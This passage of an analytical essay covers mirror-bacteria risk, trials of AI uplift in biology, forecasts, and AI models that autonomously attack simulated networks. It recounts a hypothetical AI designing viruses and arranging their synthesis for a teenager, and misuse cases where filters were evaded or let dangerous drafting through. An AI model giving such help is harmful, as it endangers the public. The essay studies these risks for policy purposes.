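The same mismatch that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also make it a poor pathogen. Many bacteria cause disease by attaching to human cells or entering them, and a mirror bacterium might be unable to do either. The British experts concluded that nobody knows how these two effects balance. This possible weakness is a good reason not to treat mirror bacteria as more powerful versions of known diseases, but it is less reassuring about a bacterium that does harm just by growing in the blood.

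Other critics point out that some sugars on the surface of microbes exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system can recognize both. It might therefore partly recognize mirror bacteria, though that might not be enough. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that anyone will make mirror organisms soon or that they would be a threat. He told Ornes that they were at "about position 382" on his list of ways humanity might come to harm.

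Scientists can settle some of this without building anything dangerous. Institut Pasteur, the French research institute, suggests putting natural bacteria into an artificial mirror environment. Chemistry works in practically the same way in both forms, so a natural bacterium would fare among mirror molecules just as a mirror bacterium would among natural ones. Relman points out that building a mirror bacterium to find out if it is dangerous would create the danger.

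The case against creating mirror bacteria does not depend on catastrophe being likely. If creating them had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 15% of humanity, the expected toll would still be about 1.2 million deaths. To justify that risk, mirror bacteria would have to offer an enormous benefit unavailable by other means, and so far nobody has identified one.

### The response since 2024

In June 2025 nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists, officials and funders met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and agreed that nobody should create mirror life. Further meetings followed in Manchester and Washington. According to Ornes, UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large funders have said they will not fund work leading to a mirror microbe. In 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international "red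 lines" well before the technology becomes feasible. According to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*, Adamala has said that virtually everyone in the small community interested in building mirror cells has agreed not to.

This is an impressive record for less than two years, but the meetings were less independent of one another than they appear. Smith's fund jointly organized the Paris conference and asked the National Academies in the United States to hold their workshop on mirror biology. Two of the 38 signatories took part in the British meeting. The measures are also mostly recommendations and funding decisions, which a company or government with its own money could ignore.

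Some scientists are still interested in creating mirror life. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, describes a lecture on the advantages of synthesizing it, which included estimates of its economic impact. Giving a lecture is far from building a bacterium, and the same meeting also covered risks and regulation.

A few researchers are preparing in case prevention fails. The British experts warned that current disease surveillance methods would miss mirror life because they recognise only molecules of natural handedness. In October 2026, *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* proposed a way to detect it using light. A working test would help with a small leak but would do little about a bacterium already established in the wild.

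Scientists disagree most sharply about how far research towards a mirror organism should go. Adamala and others would stop short of making mirror ribosomes, which would let a cell make its own mirror proteins. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to develop them because they might produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry can. He says that mirror organisms are far beyond present science, and that people should not confuse them with mirror molecules.

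Zhu has a point about the drugs. Adamala and colleagues say there are other ways to make mirror molecules, but according to the British notes, chemists can't yet produce some of the most promising ones at scale. However, Adamala thinks getting from a mirror ribosome to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. If she is right, Zhu's line leaves much less room for error than hers.

### Did the warning spread the idea?

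Anyone who wants to kill huge numbers of people can now read in *Science* that mirror bacteria might do it. Church told *Harvard Magazine*, in a remark quoted in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, that a sufficiently mischievous person could start with what scientists had already published. More public discussion of whether mirror bacteria can be built presumably makes that person's work a little easier.

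But keeping quiet would also have been risky. The idea had been in print since 1992, and American, Chinese and German public funders were paying for work on mirror biology. The technical report concluded that well-meaning scientists would probably create mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post from December 2024, says the threat is avoidable "only if we have common knowledge of it". A private campaign would have faced the same problem as Bostrom's imaginary Szilard, who fails because he can't persuade physicists to stop publishing without telling them why.

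Timing also favoured publication. A funder could act on the warning the next day, whereas a terrorist would need hundreds of millions of dollars and technology that did not yet exist. Esvelt was therefore consistent in publishing this warning while wanting researchers not to identify pandemic viruses, which thousands of people might already be able to make. Even so, he and his colleagues consulted privately for almost three years before they published.

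### When people can leave a ball in the urn

Restraint was unusually easy for four reasons. Few laboratories could attempt the work. The long lead time let scientists debate it before companies had products to defend. Most of the foreseeable benefits come from mirror molecules, so giving up mirror organisms meant losing little. Anyone trying to build a mirror organism would also have to pass through several difficult intermediate steps, which give regulators points at which to set limits.

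A technology that many people want would lack the third of these advantages, and probably the first two as well. The prospect of profit attracts more laboratories, which speeds up progress. The intermediate steps might still be visible, but stopping at one is harder if each is valuable in itself. The argument over ribosomes is a small example, since scientists who readily gave up mirror bacteria can't agree to give up a component that might be useful.

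The history of genetic engineering supports the same conclusion. In the 1970s many biologists wanted to move genes between organisms, but some feared that they might create dangerous microbes. They accepted a moratorium and met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss rules. Luis Campos, a historian of science, told Ornes that the meeting was messy and that participants started writing guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability. The US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines in June 1976, and the research went ahead. Scientists had agreed to a pause and some precautions, but not to giving up such an attractive technology. These measures were enough because the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared, but they would not have been enough for a black ball.

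Restraint over mirror bacteria may also get harder with time. The UN board warns that progress with mirror molecules could make an organism cheaper to build, so a wider range of people might try, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* adds that AI is bringing the technology closer. If the cost began at $500 million and halved every five years, it would be about $8 million after 30 years, less than Aum spent on its biological weapons. The halving time is only a guess, though the price of gene-length DNA has fallen much faster. A promise among today's few laboratories would not bind a group like Aum, so governments would need enforceable controls on the key components well before the price fell that far.

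## AI help in biology: trials, thresholds and forecasts

If AI could supply the biological skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked, a similar group or a single person might succeed where the cult failed. Most of the worry concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have tested several times whether these models make people better at potentially dangerous biology, and the results depend a lot on the kind of test.

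### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task beyond what other available resources allow. Anyone can already search for papers and watch videos online, so researchers usually compare people who have AI and the internet with people who have the internet alone. If a share *a* of the first group succeeds and a share *b* of the second, uplift can mean either the ratio *a*/*b* or the difference *a* − *b*.

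The ratio between two success rates and the difference between them can give very different impressions. If AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, the ratio is 5, but almost everybody still fails. If it raises the chance from 40% to 60%, the ratio is only 1.5, but one in five of those who try succeeds because of AI. The number of extra successes is the difference multiplied by the number of people who try, and this number is what matters for a Type-1 vulnerability.

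The quickest way to look for dangerous ability is to give the model a written test. This measures what the model knows, which may be much more than a beginner can get out of it. In a planning exercise, people write a plan for a biological task with or without AI, and experts grade the plans. This shows whether people can ask the right questions, but nobody carries out the plan, so a grader may overlook a mistake that would have ruined it. Only a laboratory trial tests whether people can do the physical work.

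Bench trials are rare because they are slow. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that the largest so far took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. A leading written test can cost about as much to develop, but researchers can then give it to each new model in a day, whereas a new bench trial needs new volunteers.

### Written tests

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. Its 322 questions concern practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment has gone wrong. Virologists with internet access scored 22% on average, even though they answered only questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored 44% and outscored 94% of the virologists. The result worried people because the team had chosen questions that test knowledge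 that is hard to look up, including some tacit knowledge.

Newer models have made many tests of this kind less useful. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, conclude that many of the tasks are no longer informative, and find that models' recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risks.

A model's high score does not mean that a beginner could use it to get the same answers. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues tested this in early 2026, in a study described in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, and reported that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology questions as novices without them. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, and that the participants did all their work on computers.

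### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of AI help in biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. After giving everyone four hours of training in using language models, the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

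The participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a published genetic sequence. They had to measure liquids accurately, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus and measure RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers had announced in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed the three middle tasks.

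| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no detectable difference on the main measure. It may have helped with growing cells, where the group with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance among all participants and met it among those who attended regularly. With so many comparisons, one such result is not strong evidence on its own. But people with AI also generally got further through the procedures, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

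Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in another analysis after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. Under their model, the probability that AI helps at least a little is 85.5%. The estimate deserves less weight than one from a planned analysis, because the researchers chose this analysis after learning that completion rates were low.

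### What the trial can and cannot rule out

Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because the actual rates were much lower, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial therefore can't rule out a moderate uplift. But a jump from 7% to 50% would have been obvious, so the models of mid-2025 very probably didn't turn ordinary novices into competent virologists.

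Less reassuringly, five people with almost no experience completed the core tasks in eight weeks using only the internet. This does not show that they could have made a weapon, because they worked in a fully equipped laboratory that somebody else had set up, some tasks were simpler than the real ones, and they never had to combine the steps into one project. But they also could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and a determined group would do both.

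The age of the models is another limit. Participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks of the study, and several generations of models have appeared since. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

The reason AI helped so little in 2025 matters for predicting what newer models will do. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that people needed to see the work being done. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. These results fit Ouagrham-Gormley's view that practical skill is the main barrier.

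But bad advice was also a barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial's conversations and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them, and a model should have been able to make that choice for them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and 12 of them completed the task, a success rate of 21%. However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41%.

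Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. If this is right, a repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift. It is hard to say how much more, because the participants who chose correctly may also have been better experimenters.

### Experts and newer systems

Nobody seems to have published a comparable bench trial with the models of 2026, so the newer evidence comes mainly from planning exercises and written tasks. These suggest that experts gain at least as much as beginners. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The accuracy of their answers rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview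 describes a trial with 33 biologists with doctorates. They averaged 64% of the available marks with a model and 37% with only the internet, but none of their plans was fully workable.

The two trials used different tasks and marking schemes, so comparing them doesn't give a rate of progress. It makes sense that experts would gain more, since they can notice a wrong answer and know what to ask next. For a Type-1 vulnerability, helping experts is less alarming than helping novices because there are far fewer experts, though they also start much closer to success.

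AI companies now sell agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In a laboratory, an agent would need judgement as well as knowledge. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and asked each what experiment to run next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they had failed to use. The score may slightly understate their ability, because the criteria came from what each laboratory had decided, and another good scientist might have chosen differently.

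In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced another benchmark, with 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. Older tests often use charts and images selected for scientific papers, and these are much tidier than what people see in the lab.

Testing a model by itself may also miss what it can do with other software. Biologists use specialized AI tools to predict protein shapes or design new proteins, but a beginner would struggle to operate them or understand the results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects agents to run these tools for people and explain the results in plain language. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that such combinations may have abilities that testers would miss by examining each part separately. The forum, an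 industry body for AI companies, helped fund the 2025 bench trial.

### What the developers say about their own models

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first product it rated "High" for biological and chemical risk. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was applying the rating as a precaution. Two months earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping with weapons, a decision it also called precautionary.

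Anthropic now uses two thresholds. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as Covid-19. In its 2026 system cards, which describe each model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

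The distinction matters because most known biological weapons fall far short of Bostrom's threshold. CB-2 is much closer to Bostrom's idea of a black ball. If Anthropic's judgement is correct, its models do not yet give small groups that kind of power, though they may make smaller attacks more likely.

Outsiders can do little to check this. A company that wants to sell a model has a reason to conclude that it is safe enough, but it may also benefit from the publicity of calling the model dangerously powerful. A precautionary rating means only that the company can no longer show that the danger is absent, not that anyone has measured it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company's 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that the evidence about today's models is no longer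 certain.

Britain is trying to build more expertise outside the AI companies. According to Hindustan Times, it recently set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money, partly to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, so the lab will have to show its independence from companies that may provide most of its resources.

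### The cases Anthropic disclosed

Real misuse could reveal things that tests do not. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for research that could help someone develop biological weapons. It withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological materials, and it does not claim that the scientists meant any harm.

In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The scientists behind it wanted to study changes that could make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and they planned to work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. The company banned the accounts, but the service's operator was back within days.

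In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The filters kept this work on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company thinks those models gave mostly clerical help. A third user had the much stronger Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on how certain viruses escape the immune system. The draft took about an hour and included the hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

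The last two cases involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person. The filters hardly interfered, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, and these users were specialists working on new molecules. One project had a plausible medical purpose. In the other, the researcher asked Claude to describe some materials vaguely in progress reports.

Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. They also provide very little evidence about lone novices, since everyone involved already had training and an institution. If any of this research led to a disaster, the most likely causes would be a laboratory accident or a government weapons programme, which belong to other parts of Bostrom's typology. The cases do show how hard it is to judge intentions from a conversation. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of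 hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The company concludes that it should offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has verified. Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, also wants to restrict those abilities to trusted researchers, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). Verification would make it harder for an anonymous novice to get access. It would do less to stop a trusted researcher who turned out to be dangerous, and it would not stop anyone from using a model from a company with looser rules.

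### What forecasters expect

Nobody has carried out a catastrophic attack with AI, so any estimate of the overall probability is a judgement. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If AI had that ability but DNA orders were subject to mandatory screening and models had better safeguards, the estimate was 0.4%.

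The median expert had not expected AI to reach that level until 2030, but o3 already had. This does not prove that the risk is now 1.5%, because the experts may have assumed that an AI with that ability would also have others, such as being useful to novices in the lab. The later trial gave some reason to doubt that a high score on the test implies those other abilities.

Forecasters overestimated the uplift in that trial too, expecting 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also asked them how likely a human-caused outbreak would be if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. They said it would be about twice as likely. This would follow if novices of this kind accounted for a quarter of the present risk and the risk from them grew fivefold,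 while the rest, from accidents, states and trained scientists, stayed the same.

A broader survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), produced more alarming estimates. In late 2025, 272 AI experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe by late 2030. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. For a category that combines weapons with cyberattacks, the average probability was above 10%, even assuming that governments and companies took practical measures to reduce the risk.

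This estimate covers cyberattacks as well as biological attacks. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and a million deaths is less than a thousandth of Bostrom's threshold. The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if present practices continued. If those risks were independent, there would be at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes within five years. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower. But the calculation suggests that people tend to give high numbers when asked about one danger at a time, so the ranking of the risks is probably more informative than the percentages.

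### Noah Smith's teenager

Noah Smith, an economics writer, describes a much more specific fear in his newsletter Noahpinion. In his scenario, set in 2029, a bright 16-year-old is furious after a romantic rejection and decides that humanity deserves to die. He finds a Chinese AI model with its safeguards removed and asks it for a virus that would kill everyone. The model designs many viruses, finds an unlicensed laboratory to make them, and has them sent to his home. He releases them in a shopping mall. They spread for weeks before anyone falls ill, and civilization collapses within months.

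Smith gives AI-enabled bioterrorism about a 10% chance of bringing down civilization and about a 30% chance of causing world-changing destruction, without saying by when. He says these numbers are off the top of his head. They are far higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's. Even a 1.5% yearly risk of a much smaller disaster, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, adds up to only 14% over ten years.

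Willingness is the easiest of the four conditions for the scenario to meet. The world has about 1.3 billion people aged 10 to 19, so if only one in a million were willing, that would still be about 1,300 people. The teenager also skips the training that might have screened him out.

The weapon's destructiveness is much more doubtful. Smith answers the objection that nature does not produce such viruses by noting that it does not produce wheels either. He adds that diseases from Europe may have killed around 90% of the people of the Americas. That is good evidence that disease can destroy societies, though those epidemics came in waves over generations, alongside conquest and forced labour. He also cites scientists at Stanford who used AI to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. But the team had to test roughly 300 designs on bacteria in a dish to find those 16. The teenager using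 the model has no such test for how a virus spreads among people.

Smith is right that a vaccine designed overnight would still take months to reach everyone. His argument applies less well to two defences that Esvelt recommends, sewage sequencing and clean indoor air, though neither exists yet on the scale needed.

The usual objection on the remaining point, access, is that someone with a virus's genetic sequence still has to produce the virus. In the bench trial, most beginners could not complete even the basic steps with AI's help. Smith's teenager avoids this problem by paying skilled people to do the laboratory work, much as Asahara relied on his chemists. The scenario therefore depends on a supplier who can build a whole contagious virus, does not recognize it or does not care, and will ship it to a stranger. A business seems unlikely to do this, since its own staff would be among the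 first exposed.

If all four conditions had to hold and each was equally likely given the others, each would need a probability of about 56% to produce Smith's 10%. That seems much too high for both the design and the supplier. Still, governments can do most about the supplier, because inspecting laboratories that make genetic material to order is far easier than watching every unhappy teenager. The rules would have to cover every such laboratory in the world, since an AI agent could contact them all in an afternoon and would need only one to accept the order.

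## AI systems that find and exploit software flaws

Smith's teenager would need somebody to make his virus. A computer attack needs no laboratory or supplier, so an AI system might do all the work at one person's request. The same system can also look for flaws on behalf of the people who have to fix them. AI could therefore make computer networks more or less vulnerable, depending on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, and how soon.

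### Simulated attacks

Some of the most detailed public tests come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that often examines new models before their release. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a small company's network. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

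AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed half of the steps on average. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, some of the rise from three to six could be luck.

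No one was defending either network, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but AISI could not say how it would do against well-defended ones.

AISI also measures progress with a set of shorter tasks. It estimates how long each would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. At the revised rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, rather than almost threefold.

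Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. But AISI could no longer measure them well, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had also timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks, so the exact doubling times are uncertain, though the upward trend is much clearer.

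### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

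AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no human security team. AISI also set up the network incorrectly, so the models started with more access to internal systems than it had intended, though without login credentials, according to its explanation quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models could break in from outside, but stronger evidence of what they could do once inside. That matters because people already get into company networks with stolen passwords.

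Even so, AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security authority, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

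### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest danger rating in its safety rules. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

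The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and devices, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found new flaws in widely used software. But neither model solved any of the challenges Irregular had labelled "Elite", and Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

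This is hard to reconcile with a rating defined by attacks on hardened systems, unless OpenAI and Irregular define "hardened" differently. Irregular's difficulty labels are also an imperfect guide to what is difficult for AI, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the "Easy" challenges and 17% of the "Hard" ones. The safest conclusion is that Astra is a major advance on its predecessor but still fails against some real targets.

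### When more effort helps attackers, and when it helps defenders

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that in many kinds of conflict, increased investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. For example, when two small armies face each other across a long border, the invader can look for a gap. If both armies keep growing, the defender eventually has enough soldiers to cover the whole border.

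Flaws in software can work the same way. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and a defender finds and fixes each one with probability *d*, independently of the attacker. The expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is *N* × *a* × (1 − *d*). The table shows this number for 100 flaws when both sides are equally good at finding them.

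| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws only the attacker finds, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | near certain |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Better tools help the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and help the defender after that. But the defender doesn't benefit much until both sides find far more than half, because a single flaw may be enough for an attack. When each side finds 90%, the attacker is still almost certain to have a flaw that the defender missed. Nobody knows where real software lies in this table, so we can't use the theory to predict whether the next generation of AI will help attackers or defenders.

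Real defenders have some advantages that the calculation leaves out. They can examine their own source code and test a program before anyone else has it. They would also gain if both sides used similar AI models and so found the same flaws. Human researchers' discoveries have not overlapped much. In a 2017 study for the RAND Corporation, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated that outsiders discovered only about 6% of a stockpile of secret flaws in a year. But programmers keep writing code with new flaws, so the supply doesn't run out.

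The calculation also treats a flaw as fixed everywhere once the defender has found it. But each owner has to install the patch, and publishing a patch helps attackers work out what was wrong. A machine whose owner never updates it is therefore exposed to flaws found by either side. It becomes steadily easier to attack as both sides find more flaws, even though the same progress eventually protects an up-to-date machine. In the table's example, the machine that is never updated is exposed to 75 flaws when each side finds half of them and 99 when each finds 90%.

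*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Toby Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) considers how easily people can fix a flaw once they know about it. Computer security researchers usually tell a program's developer about a flaw and later publish it. This often works well because the developer can write one patch and easily copy it to millions of machines. Human bodies and buildings can't be patched this way. Learning that people are vulnerable to a new virus does not make anyone immune, and a city can't replace its buildings whenever someone thinks of a new way to damage them. Publishing dangerous knowledge is therefore usually riskier in biology than in computing, as Esvelt argues about pandemic viruses.

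### Giving defenders the strongest models first

Better tools may favour attackers for a while, so it makes sense to give them to defenders first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected technology companies and organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, limiting access to its most powerful cyber tools (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). OpenAI's access programme is called Daybreak, and Google has one too, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

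Defenders have used these models to find many flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said in April 2026 that one update fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Mythos Preview. It argued that flaws are finite and that defenders may at last be able to find them all, which is the outcome that favours defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory. Firefox is an unusually favourable case, though, because one organization controls the code and most copies update themselves. Irregular is also reporting the flaws Astra found to the people responsible for the affected products.

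The restrictions hinder defenders outside these programmes. Technicians at a small hospital, for example, have to work with weaker tools, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work by misclassifying it as misuse. But if OpenAI gave everyone full access, attackers would get the same abilities at the same time as defenders.

### How long patches take to arrive

Finding flaws early helps only if people install the patches. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry attack used two months later. WannaCry still disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and other health service trusts, according to the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending. The trusts could have protected themselves with fairly simple measures.

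In the 2024 edition of its yearly data breach study, the American telecommunications company Verizon measured how long organizations typically take to deal with software flaws on a US government list of those that attackers already use. These flaws ought to be the most urgent, but organizations had still not dealt with 85% of them after 30 days, 47% after 60 days, 20% after 180 days and 8% after a year.

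Hospitals and utilities can have good reasons for being slow to patch flaws. Installing a patch may mean shutting down a machine that patients or customers depend on, and a faulty patch could do as much harm as an attack. Some of their equipment can't be patched at all. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* describes old systems in the energy sector that nobody meant to connect to the internet. The NCSC now advises organizations to deal with flaws within hours, which many hospitals and utilities could not do with their current equipment and staff.

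### Is the head start long enough?

The head start lasts until attackers can get similar abilities without restrictions, most obviously from open-weight models. Developers publish these models' parameters, so anyone can run them privately, remove the safeguards and keep them permanently. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reaches a similar figure for a newer model, using an index compiled by the research organization Epoch AI.

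Combining this gap with Verizon's figures gives a rough answer if we assume defenders find a flaw on the day they get a new model. Google's security researchers commonly give developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so 90 days is a reasonable guess for a slow fix. The table shows what share of these flaws organizations would still have open when an open-weight model caught up.

| Head start | If the developer takes 90 days to write a patch | If the developer takes two weeks |
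|---|---|---|
| 4 months | About 85% | Between 20% and 47% |
| 7 months | Between 20% and 47% | Just under 20% |

The head start is probably long enough for browsers and phones that update themselves. It is too short for most hospitals and utilities unless they install updates much faster or protect old equipment in other ways, such as disconnecting it from the internet. The table is also based on the optimistic assumption that defenders find every flaw on the first day.

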